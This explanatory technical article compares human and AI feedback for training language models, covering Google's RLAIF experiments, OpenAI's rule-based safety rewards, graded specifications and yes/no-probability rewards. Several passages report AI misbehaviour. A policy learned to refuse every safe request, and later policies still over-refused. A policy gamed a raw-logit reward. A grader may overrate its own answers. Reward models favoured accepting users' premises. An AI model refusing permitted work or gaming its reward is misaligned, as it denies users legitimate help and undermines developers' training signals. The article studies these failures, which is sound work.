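|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
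| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

In almost two years, scores rose by about 30 points where the labels have a right answer, but by less than two where they record preferences. Disagreement among people probably limits the preference scores. If the human labels are noisy, even an ideal evaluator would disagree with many of them, and an evaluator that stops improving at 85% may be more accurate than the labels it is tested against.

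Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement overstates a judge's skill, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has 84.9% agreement but a kappa of only 0.51. Correcting for chance cannot explain the whole drop, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The agreement rate leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges failing to recognize ties.

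### Training and rating the policies

All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2 XS. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels started from a version already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, while the one trained on human labels started from the plain model. Each was about one percentage point more accurate from its own starting point than from the other's, so the difference probably favors neither kind of label.

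The researchers trained the policies with a KL penalty and a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. To choose the final version of each policy, they had a language model compare responses from four high-reward candidates with the baseline's, and read roughly a dozen examples themselves. AI judgments therefore had a small influence on the policy trained on human labels too.

Human raters then ranked responses from several policies side by side, without ties. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning. For summaries, this was PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and for dialogue, it was an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS. Across all the paper's evaluations, raters judged about 2,000 items, with three people judging each one. Win rates in brackets are statistically adjusted for length.

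| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant, and neither head-to-head result differs significantly from 50%. For harmlessness, raters judged each response on its own, because many pairs were equally safe. They called 88% of responses harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. The gap between AI and human labels is significant, and adjusting for length widens it slightly, to 91% against 78%.

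The harmlessness result is harder to interpret than the other two because a flat refusal counts as harmless, and the researchers did not measure whether these policies remained useful. In one worked example in the evaluator's prompt, the less harmful reply to a question about embezzlement is an evasive request for clarification. The policy trained on AI labels may have become safer, more evasive or both.

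Lee and colleagues also read the summaries and found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as an author's age, when the policy trained on AI labels did not. The latter sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that was not in the post. A blind rating of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference between the two policies.

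### What the tie can support

Human labels could still have a small advantage that these tests would miss, even though the difference was not statistically significant. The paper reports a p-value of 0.07 for a three-point gap between two other win rates, which implies very roughly 1,500 ratings per comparison. If those ratings were independent, a head-to-head result would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. But three people rated each item, and if they mostly agreed, the margin is closer to four points. Results also varied between rounds of evaluation. A policy trained with the main labeling prompt beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main comparison and 67% in the experiment on prompts.

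The reward models differed more than the policies did. The model trained on human labels predicted held-out human labels with 79.3% accuracy for summaries and 76.0% for helpfulness, compared with 74.2% and 67.8% for the model trained on AI labels. Lee and colleagues point out that the model trained on human labels has an advantage because its training and test labels come from the same source. Part of its lead may come from learning those annotators' habits, which does not help train a policy whose responses new raters prefer.

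Both policies may also have learned the same simple habits from their reward models, such as writing longer summaries. Summaries from the baseline averaged 132 characters, while those from the two trained policies averaged 161 and 164. Adjusting for length removes about half of each policy's advantage over the baseline, measured as its win rate above 50%. If much of what raters liked was easy to learn from either set of labels, the comparison was unlikely to reveal differences in how well the policies learned the rest. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers corrected for length.

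Pooling human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone. A summarization policy whose reward model was trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy that used only human labels. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the one trained with pooled labels 48% of the time. Neither difference is statistically significant. The AI labels may have added no information beyond the human labels, or a policy as small as PaLM 2 XS may have had no room to improve. Pooling is also a crude way to combine the labels, and statistical methods can instead use a few human labels to correct many AI ones.

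The tasks were easy to evaluate. A Reddit post and two summaries of about 30 words fit in a short prompt, which contains everything needed to check the summaries. Judging a long report or a medical opinion requires knowledge from outside the prompt, so equal results on summaries are weak evidence about such work. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

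### The cost of a label

The 2023 cost estimate used GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 supplied the labels. A summarization prompt averaged 830 tokens and an explanation 61. At $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, two passes cost

2 × (0.830 × $0.03 + 0.061 × $0.06) = $0.057

or about six cents. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, so a person's comparison of two summaries with a post, 304 words in all, came to $0.67. For all 92,000 pairs, that is about $5,500 against $62,000. The human figure leaves out the cost of training annotators, and the AI figure leaves out the work of setting up the labeling.

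The cost of processing the prompts has since dropped by a factor of twelve or more. At the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list, processing both prompts would cost 0.4 cents with GPT-5.4 and 0.025 cents with GPT-OSS-120b, compared with five cents with GPT-4. But current evaluators may write far more than 61 tokens of reasoning, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. Reading off "yes" or "no" without reasoning avoids that expense.

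### Scoring each response directly

Lee and colleagues also tested direct scoring, with PaLM 2 XS as the evaluator. They prompted it for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). They then took its probabilities for the ten possible scores, scaled them to sum to 1 and calculated the weighted average score. If the probabilities are 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8, the average is 7.1. They rescaled the average to run from −1 to 1, which turns 7.1 into (7.1 − 5.5) / 4.5 = 0.36, and used the result as the reward.

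A yes probability is the same calculation on a scale with two grades, 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Both rewards have a fixed range, so they cannot grow without limit near certainty as a yes/no margin can. Small differences still matter because Google's training objective weighted the reward at 0.95 and the KL penalty at 0.05. Under the best policy, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's odds relative to the other by e^(0.95 × 0.222 / 0.05), or about 68.

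On summaries, the policy trained by direct scoring beat the baseline 74% of the time, significantly more often than the 68% for a policy trained with a reward model distilled from PaLM 2 XS's preference labels. When raters compared the two policies with each other, they preferred the direct-scoring policy 60% of the time, or 56% after the adjustment for length. On helpful dialogue, direct scoring beat the baseline 66% of the time.

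Lee and colleagues attribute direct scoring's advantage on summaries to avoiding the losses of distillation and a fixed reward model that goes stale. But the two methods also gave PaLM 2 XS different tasks. To produce labels for distillation, it compared two summaries, and on 56% of pairs it chose the same position even after their order was swapped. For direct scoring, it judged one summary at a time, so this position bias could not arise.

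Distillation may have improved the labels. The reward model matched held-out human labels 66.4% of the time, while the evaluator's own labels matched 62.7%, though on a different sample of pairs. Errors from position bias would partly average out over a large training set. To separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the question the evaluator was asked, the researchers would have had to distill the 1–10 scores into a reward model and compare it with using the scores directly.

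Other results show that a trained reward model can outperform language models used as judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* combined the language models that had helped label its data into one judge, which averaged 86.0 across seven benchmarks. The best reward model trained on the data averaged 88.6. The combined judge scored higher on two tests of correctness but lower on most of the others, which mainly measure subjective preferences. People had guided the labeling, so the reward model was trained on information that the judges lacked.

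Direct scoring can also compare responses with each other. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and an evaluator compares every pair in both orders on a scale from −2 to 2. A response's reward is its average result against the others. This keeps the comparison format without a fixed set of preference labels, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

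### Whether the gain comes from a stronger model

The main evaluator was much larger than the policy, so the AI labels may have worked by passing on a stronger model's abilities. If so, training the policy on the stronger model's own responses might work just as well. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), using about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

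In their version of RLAIF, the researchers first fine-tuned a pre-trained model on example responses to 10% of the instructions. For each remaining instruction, GPT-4 or Claude chose between a response from this model and one from the model that had written the examples. The researchers then trained the policy on these hard labels with DPO, without a reward model. They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on example responses to all the instructions. They scored each method by how often the labeling model, given the labeling prompt, preferred the trained model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model.

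When GPT-3.5 had written the examples, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate by more than ten points for most models. But fine-tuning on examples written by GPT-4 or Claude, without any feedback, did as well or better. When the same strong model wrote the examples and supplied the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the usual gains come almost entirely from using a weak model to write the examples and a strong one to judge the responses. The result is striking because the policy was trained on the same preferences later used to grade it, which favored feedback.

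They illustrate one possible cause with a simulation of 100 possible responses ranked by quality. A strong model's responses cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak model's around the 40th. Imitating the strong model gives a higher average reward than learning from 500,000 labeled pairs of the weak model's responses, because those pairs contain almost no excellent responses to reinforce. Learning from feedback could give the higher reward if the weak model sometimes produced responses above the 80th percentile.

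How much a model gained from feedback depended more on the model than on the quality of the sampled responses. When the researchers trained Mistral 7B on labeled pairs of responses from the weaker Llama 7B, its win rate was 68.5%, close to the 71.1% it reached with its own pairs. Llama 7B's win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6% with Mistral's pairs.

Google's summarization experiment has the mismatch that Sharma and colleagues describe. The baseline had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and raters preferred the summaries of the policy trained on AI labels to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not try fine-tuning PaLM 2 XS on summaries written by PaLM 2 L, which might have worked as well as reinforcement learning. The tie between human and AI labels still holds, since both policies started from the same baseline and the human-trained one beat the Reddit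 summaries just as often.

Two of Google's results also show that the evaluator does not need to be stronger than the policy. When the labels came from PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy, raters still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's in 68% of comparisons. The rate with PaLM 2 L was 71%, and the difference was not significant. In direct scoring for helpfulness, the evaluator was the same model the policy started from, so it was no more capable than the policy was before training. Judging a finished response can evidently be easier than writing a good one, even for the same model.

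Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare responses than to write excellent ones, whereas a language model may use less computation to write a response than to read two. Their main results also involved no human labels or raters. Their work therefore addresses whether AI feedback is worthwhile when a strong model can write examples, but does not settle whether AI labels can replace human ones. They add that AI feedback may still be a cheap way to make models safer, which their instruction-following tests did not cover.

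### Later comparisons with human labels

More recent experiments have tested AI labels from weaker and cheaper models. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a small language model first learns from human-labeled pairs and then labels a larger unlabeled set. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which builds on this method, reports that policies trained on the small model's labels with DPO sometimes matched or beat policies trained on human labels. The method still needs human labels to train the labeler, whereas Google's evaluator was not trained on any human labels for the task.

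A tie or a win for AI labels under one training algorithm may not carry over to another. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to compare policies trained on 50,000 of the original labels with policies trained on labels from a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. In a small human evaluation, the probe's labels did better with IPO, a variant of DPO, and worse with DPO itself, which is more sensitive to labeling errors.

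AI feedback can also weaken abilities that preference ratings don't measure. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) found that conventional RLAIF lowered models' scores in most tests of general knowledge and grade-school math, which Google's study did not include. Training on easy comparisons first and gradually moving to harder ones preserved or improved the scores. The experiment had no matching policy trained on human labels, so the lower scores may come from preference training in general rather than from the AI evaluator.

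## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: yes/no judgments combined by a small fitted model

OpenAI's method for safety training asks an evaluator narrow yes/no questions, such as whether a response contains a short apology, instead of asking for one overall grade, as Google's direct-scoring experiment did. A small fitted model combines the yes probabilities into a reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains the method and compares it with training on human safety labels. The evaluator scores responses throughout reinforcement learning, so its judgments are not distilled into a reward model. A conventional reward model, trained on human labels for helpfulness, supplies the rest of the reward. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

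The researchers wanted more control than human labeling gave them. In one experiment, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means collecting new labels.

### Splitting a policy into propositions

The method starts from two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behavior policy assigns a response type to each category. A request for criminal advice calls for a hard refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A user who mentions wanting to die should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no self-harm methods. The model should comply with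 safe requests, including those that only touch on a sensitive subject, such as classifying a hateful text.

The researchers broke these descriptions into 21 propositions that are each true or false of a response. One is that the response criticizes the user's request or values, and another that it refers to a policy or law. The response type determines whether a proposition counts for or against a response. Encouraging professional help, for example, is required in a soft refusal but counts against a hard one.

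The evaluator judges each proposition separately. Its prompt contains a description of the policies, worked examples and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The researchers use the probabilities of those two tokens to estimate the probability that the proposition is true. They chose narrow questions because, in their experience, language models are more accurate at answering these than at rating a response against a whole policy. The evaluator was fine-tuned only to be helpful, with no safety training, because such a model was more precise at identifying disallowed content.

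The propositions also define five classes of response: ideal, acceptable with imperfect style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. To get the class probabilities, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the propositions attached to each class, which treats the judgments as independent, and scale the five products to sum to 1. An ideal hard refusal has to meet 14 conditions, so even if the evaluator gives each one a probability of 0.95, the product is only 0.95^14 = 0.49. One clear fault lowers it to about 0.03, so the product still clearly separates ideal refusals from flawed ones.

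### The reward formula and the hinge loss

For a prompt x and a response y, the total reward is

total(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_N · φ_N(x, y)

where r is the score from the helpfulness reward model, each φ is a feature (the probability of a proposition or a class), and each w is the weight on that feature. Hard refusals have 20 features, 15 for propositions and five for classes. Soft refusals have 23, and prompts with which the model should comply have 18.

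The researchers find the weights by fitting them to pairs of responses whose correct order they already know. For each pair, they minimize a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + total(x, worse) − total(x, better))

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1, so such a pair no longer affects the weights. The cross-entropy loss with hard labels instead keeps falling as the gap grows. Fitting changes only the weights, not the evaluator or the helpfulness reward model.

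In an invented example, a user asks how to break into a neighbor's car. A simplified set of rules sorts responses into three classes by whether they refuse, are judgmental, or comply. An ideal response refuses, is not judgmental and does not comply. A less good one refuses but is judgmental, and an unacceptable one complies. A plain refusal is therefore ideal, a refusal that calls the user shameful is less good, and a response that gives instructions is unacceptable.

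For the plain refusal, the evaluator gives probabilities of 0.98 for "refuses", 0.05 for "judgmental" and 0.01 for "complies". The product for the ideal class is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.922. The less good class gets 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.049, and the unacceptable class gets 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.980, gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.

| | Plain refusal | Judgmental refusal | Instructions |
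|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses (weight 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Judgmental (weight −0.5) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Complies (weight −1) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Ideal (weight 2) | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Less good (weight 0) | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Unacceptable (weight −2) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Rule-based reward | 2.32 | 0.16 | −2.98 |
| Helpfulness reward | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Total reward | 2.52 | 0.66 | −1.08 |

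The helpfulness reward model scores the instructions highest, so with all weights at zero the ranking is exactly backward and the average loss over the three pairs is 2.13. With the weights in the table, every gap exceeds 1 and the loss is zero. Halving the weights would keep the order correct but shrink the gaps to between 0.17 and 0.95, for an average loss of 0.37. Scaling each weight to about 77% of its value in the table would be enough to bring the loss to zero. The fitting procedure also penalizes large weights, so it favors smaller values like these, and the rules override the helpfulness score only about as much as the correct ranking requires.

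The size of the rule-based reward matters, as well as which responses it favors. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the class weights by hand, from 1 for ideal responses down to −1 for disallowed content. A medium-sized policy trained this way gave an ideal hard refusal only 2.9% of the time, apparently because the rule-based reward was too small relative to the helpfulness reward. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, and fitting them instead gave 76.7%.

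Because the features are probabilities, near-certain judgments cannot produce the huge reward gaps that margins can. The fit can also correct some miscalibration. If an evaluator's probability for "contains an apology" is 0.8 with an apology and 0.6 without one, a weight five times as large gives the same reward gap as a perfect classifier would. The fit cannot correct a bias that depends on the text unless the fitting data contains examples that show it.

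### Synthetic rankings and 518 hand-labeled responses

The researchers got ranked responses for the fit by prompting a helpful-only model to write four responses to each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts. For a request that should get a hard refusal, they might ask for an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response with the disallowed content. The ranking follows from the rules, so nobody has to compare the responses. The researchers also used the ideal responses for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

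Automatic filters check that each response has the intended traits, partly by using the same propositions, which is somewhat circular. If the evaluator consistently misclassifies firm wording as judgmental, it can let mislabeled examples into the fitting data and later make the same error on the policy's responses.

To guard against this, the researchers hand-labeled 518 synthetic responses: 268 for prompts that call for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. They repeatedly revised the evaluator's prompts to bring its answers closer to these labels. The set is much smaller than the human safety data, which has roughly 27,000 responses, but each response in it needs a label for every relevant proposition, which makes about 7,600 yes/no judgments in all. Fitting the weights afterward takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough.

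Accuracy on the hand-labeled set rose steeply with the evaluator's size. In the table, a ranking error is a pair in which a flawed response gets a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Evaluator | Training compute relative to the largest | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
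| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The largest evaluator is comparable in size to GPT-4. Its 93.6% accuracy is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same responses they used to measure it. It was weakest at judging whether a response fully complied with a request, at 82.9%.

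The smaller evaluators' accuracy scores are less informative than they seem. On threatening language, the extra small model was right 2.9% of the time and the small model 97.6%. These figures add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that each model gave nearly the same answer every time. Since threats are rare, the extra small model was probably answering "yes" to everything, while the small model was probably answering "no" and so scored well without detecting threats.

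Even with an evaluator that was wrong more often than right, the fitted reward misranked only 5.2% of pairs for hard refusals. The helpfulness reward model could not separate these responses alone, so the information must have come from the propositions. A probability can move in the right direction without crossing 0.5 and changing the verdict, and the linear model can use that movement. This is good evidence for reading probabilities instead of counting yes and no answers. Reading probabilities helped much less with safe requests, where the fitted reward still misranked a third of the pairs.

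Larger evaluators also produced policies that refused fewer safe requests, while safety stayed about the same. Apparently a weak evaluator is enough to teach a model to refuse, but a strong one is needed to teach it which requests not to refuse.

### The comparison with human labels

For the main comparison, Mu and colleagues trained three large policies with PPO. The first used only helpfulness data. The second added human safety labels for the same 6,700 prompts. For each prompt, annotators who had spent months labeling similar ones rated four responses from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal response. The ratings went into the reward model's training data, and the ideal responses went into the fine-tuning data. The third replaced this human safety data with the synthetic ideal responses and the rule-based reward.

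Members of the research team then judged responses from each policy without seeing which policy had produced them. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The raters decided that a model should comply with 283 of the prompts and give a hard refusal to 70.

| Policy | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
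|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. On F1, the rule-based policy clearly beats the one trained on human labels. It leads the policy with no safety data by only 1.3 points, and the standard errors of the two scores are 0.7 and 0.8, so that lead could be chance. A developer worried mainly about dangerous answers would choose the policy trained on human labels, which produced none. But that policy also refused harmless requests, including one for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

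The safety column makes all three policies look safer than they are. With 70 prompts, a rate of 93.6% would have a standard error of 2.9 points, but the paper reports 1.3, which corresponds to about 350 responses. The percentages therefore seem to include answers to safe prompts, which can hardly be unsafe. If every unsafe answer came from the 70 dangerous prompts, the failure rate on those prompts was roughly 30% for the helpful-only policy and 13% for the rule-based one. On that assumption, the rules prevented more than half of the unsafe answers, while human labels prevented all of them.

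Tests on more prompts support the same ranking. Llama Guard 2, Meta's moderation model, rated responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat. It classified 85.7% of the helpful-only policy's responses as safe, compared with 98.8% for the policy trained on human labels and 95.2% for the rule-based policy. On 198 safe prompts from XSTest, as judged by GPT-4, the helpful-only policy answered 100%, the human-label policy 95.5% and the rule-based policy 99.5%. These checks matter because the automated metrics for the paper's internal test prompts reuse the training propositions, so consistent evaluator mistakes during training could reappear in those metrics and go unnoticed.

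Another weakness is that the human raters worked on the method they were testing, though their knowledge of the policies makes their judgments consistent. The models' names were hidden, but a rater could have learned to recognize the models by their wording. In the two hard-refusal examples that the paper prints, the model trained with rule-based rewards says "My apologies" both times, while the model trained on human labels says "Sorry". Still, deciding whether a response refuses a request leaves little room for favoritism.

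Training on human labels also produced better-formed refusals. Among medium-sized policies, the one trained on human labels gave an ideal hard refusal 93.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the rule-based one, even though the rules were written to specify that form and the metric was built from the propositions. The large policies scored about the same on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

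The experiment replaces human labels only for safety. The helpfulness reward still comes from human comparisons, and it is used even on safety-related prompts. When the researchers removed it from those prompts and trained on the rules alone, the policy refused slightly more safe requests. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety labels also cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points compared with that model alone.

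### The policy that refused every safe request

The human baseline in the comparison was a second attempt. The first policy trained on the human safety labels had a perfect safety score because it refused everything, including every safe request in the evaluation set.

The researchers had told annotators to collect varied responses to each prompt, but hadn't specified how often a safe prompt should come with a bad refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. This imbalance distorted the result even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

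If a reward model could learn only a fixed bonus for refusing, and refusals won three comparisons for every one they lost, the Bradley-Terry loss would set the bonus at ln 3, or 1.1, so the model would favor refusals even on safe prompts. The real reward model distinguished between prompts to some extent, and on safe prompts it gave refusals and helpful answers nearly the same average score. That still ruined the policy, probably because a stock refusal is much easier to produce than a good answer and scores almost as high.

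To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the inferior responses for each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained reward model, which became the baseline in the comparison, no longer favored refusing everything. The policy trained with it still refused 15.3% of the safe requests.

### Whether distilling rules loses information

Mu and colleagues see the episode as an example of a general problem with distillation. To teach a reward model a set of instructions, the training data has to cover all of them in the right proportions, and the model doesn't learn what the data leaves out. A rule-based reward applies the instructions directly. If the policy refuses a safe request during training, the rules penalize that refusal even if no dataset included one like it.

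This argument mixes two problems. In the episode, most of the comparisons lacked information about bad refusals before any reward model was trained on them. An AI evaluator labeling the same sets of responses would have left the same gap. A reward model can reproduce the differences between an evaluator's margins only if comparisons link the relevant responses, and two-thirds of the safe prompts had no comparison showing that a refusal was bad. The repair, adding refusals from a short list, also shows that a reward model can learn at least most of the missing rule once the data contains it.

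None of the paper's experiments directly tests how much skipping distillation helped, though OpenAI had the data to do so. The synthetic responses cover good and bad behavior by design and come with rankings. The researchers could have trained a reward model on those rankings and compared the resulting policy with one trained on the rules directly. The comparison with human labels cannot isolate the effect of skipping distillation because it changes the labelers, the fine-tuning examples and the form of the reward together.

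The rule-based reward also has an advantage unrelated to distillation. An automatic classifier labels each training prompt with the type of response it should get, and that label determines which rules apply. This settles the hardest question, whether to refuse the request, before the reward is computed, while the conventional reward model has to infer the answer from the prompt. Human labelers agreed with the automatic label for 85% of the prompts it marked as safe to answer and 90% of those it marked for hard refusal, so the classifier's errors also affect the reward. A distilled reward model could take the same label as an input, which would make the comparison fairer.

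Direct scoring still requires balanced data, but in the prompts rather than in the comparisons used to train a reward model. Mu and colleagues found that changing the ratio of dangerous to safe prompts during reinforcement learning shifted the policy between refusing too much and refusing too little. With the default mix, soft refusals were poor in style, and the policy improved when the researchers raised the number of self-harm prompts to about the number of safe ones.

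Other experiments do show that distillation can lose information. Anthropic's smaller reward models failed to learn distinctions that were present in the labels, and a small model trained on GPT-4o's labels was much worse than GPT-4o at judging difficult pairs. Information loss is therefore a risk, especially for small reward models, but OpenAI's episode is weak evidence of it.

Converting a reward model into written rules also loses information. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to search for written grading criteria that would make a reasoning model agree with an existing reward model. With these criteria, the reasoning model agreed on about 76% of new pairs with a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Some of the remaining disagreement probably reflects preferences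 that are hard to put into words, and some reflects the reasoning model's errors.

Some of what the reward model had learned was undesirable. The criteria recovered from it ranked concrete results above accuracy, and accepting the user's premise above questioning it. In a separate test on web design, a reward model trained on people's visual preferences chose a page with broken buttons because its layout looked better. Information that written rules leave out can therefore be valuable human judgment or unintended bias, and Sodhi and colleagues' method makes it easier to tell which.

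The best argument for keeping the rules outside the reward model is that researchers can correct them quickly. If they improve the prompt for one proposition, the change applies to every response the evaluator scores from then on. With human labels, researchers may discover a mistake in the instructions only after reinforcement learning has finished, and fixing it can mean discarding data or collecting it again. The drawback of keeping the rules separate is that the evaluator has to judge more than a dozen propositions for each response throughout training.

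### Grading against written specifications since 2024

OpenAI has since moved from separate propositions toward evaluators that read whole policies. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method, introduced for the company's first reasoning models, the o-series, that also teaches the trained model the text of the rules. A model first writes reasoning and answers with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, and a second model that can read the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. During reinforcement learning, the second model, still with access to the policy, supplies a reward.

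OpenAI argues that RLHF and Constitutional AI use written rules only to produce labels, so the trained model never learns the rules themselves. Mu and colleagues make a similar argument about the reward model rather than the policy. Rule-based rewards do not solve the problem OpenAI describes, since the policy they train also receives only a score.

The 2025 method for GPT-5 changes how helpfulness and safety combine. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply two scores between 0 and 1:

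reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score measures how well the response follows the written policy for its category, with partial credit for minor violations. The helpfulness score can be high if the response does what the user asked or offers safe alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a detailed answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0 gets a reward of 0, while a refusal with useful alternatives might score 0.5 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, for a reward of 0.5. In the additive formula of 2024, a high enough helpfulness score could in principle make up for unsafe content. Multiplication prevents this for severe violations but not for mild ones. A response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 would get a reward of 0.54, more than the fully safe refusal.

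The ideal refusal has also changed. The 2024 rules required a hard refusal to contain only the refusal. On the scale Yuan and colleagues use to test their models, such a response gets the lowest of four helpfulness grades. Changes like this make written criteria attractive, because human labels collected under the old standard would now train the wrong behavior.

To test the new reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training: one used the older refusal method and the other used the new method. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other's. They judged the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%, and the rest were ties. These reviewers were more independent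 than the raters in the 2024 experiment. But neither model served as a baseline for training on human safety labels, so the result shows the value of a better standard rather than of AI grading.

OpenAI has described its grading for evaluations in more detail. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tests models on 596 prompts that cover the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It writes a score from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. That highest rate calls for some caution because GPT-5 Thinking was grading its own responses, and models can overrate their own answers.

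Guo and Wolfe found that the short note made grading more accurate, although the Model Spec should in theory be enough. Policies were split into propositions to narrow the question, and stronger models evidently still benefit from this. The grader's score comes from repeated written verdicts rather than token probabilities, which makes sense for a reasoning model because its final token often reflects little of its uncertainty. In describing its newer training rewards, OpenAI does not say whether they use token probabilities.

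Written rules cover only part of what OpenAI now trains for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that no single method teaches all the behavior in the Model Spec and that deliberative alignment is not a complete solution. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for broad traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The trained model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training data, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

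In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Such judgment is harder to express as propositions. Mu and colleagues had already expected trouble with subjective tasks such as judging an essay, and suggested leaving qualities like coherence to human labels. An evaluator can give a yes/no answer on whether a response is faithful to human intent, but the question leaves it the same broad discretion that OpenAI's researchers criticized in Constitutional AI.

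## Training directly on the probability of yes: ZYN and RLME

OpenAI's rule-based rewards still depended on a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness. Two smaller projects dropped the reward model and rewarded each response according to how an evaluator answered a yes/no question about it. Gallego called the 2023 version ZYN, for "zero-shot reward models with yes-no questions". Rentschler and Roberts tested a similar method, RLME, in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) and trained long enough to see it break down.

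### Why the raw "Yes" logit fails

In ZYN, the evaluator takes a text and a question such as "Is this movie review positive?" In preliminary experiments, Gallego used the "Yes" logit itself as the reward, but the policy soon collapsed because training it to raise that logit also raised the logits of related tokens such as "No".

In the carpet example, the logits for response A were 4.1 for "Yes" and 2.6 for "No". If the policy produces a wording that raises them to 9.1 and 7.8, a reward equal to the raw "Yes" logit goes up by 5, but the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.3 and the yes probability from 0.82 to 0.79. Only differences between logits affect the evaluator's predictions, so a policy rewarded on the raw logit can raise all the logits together instead of improving its text.

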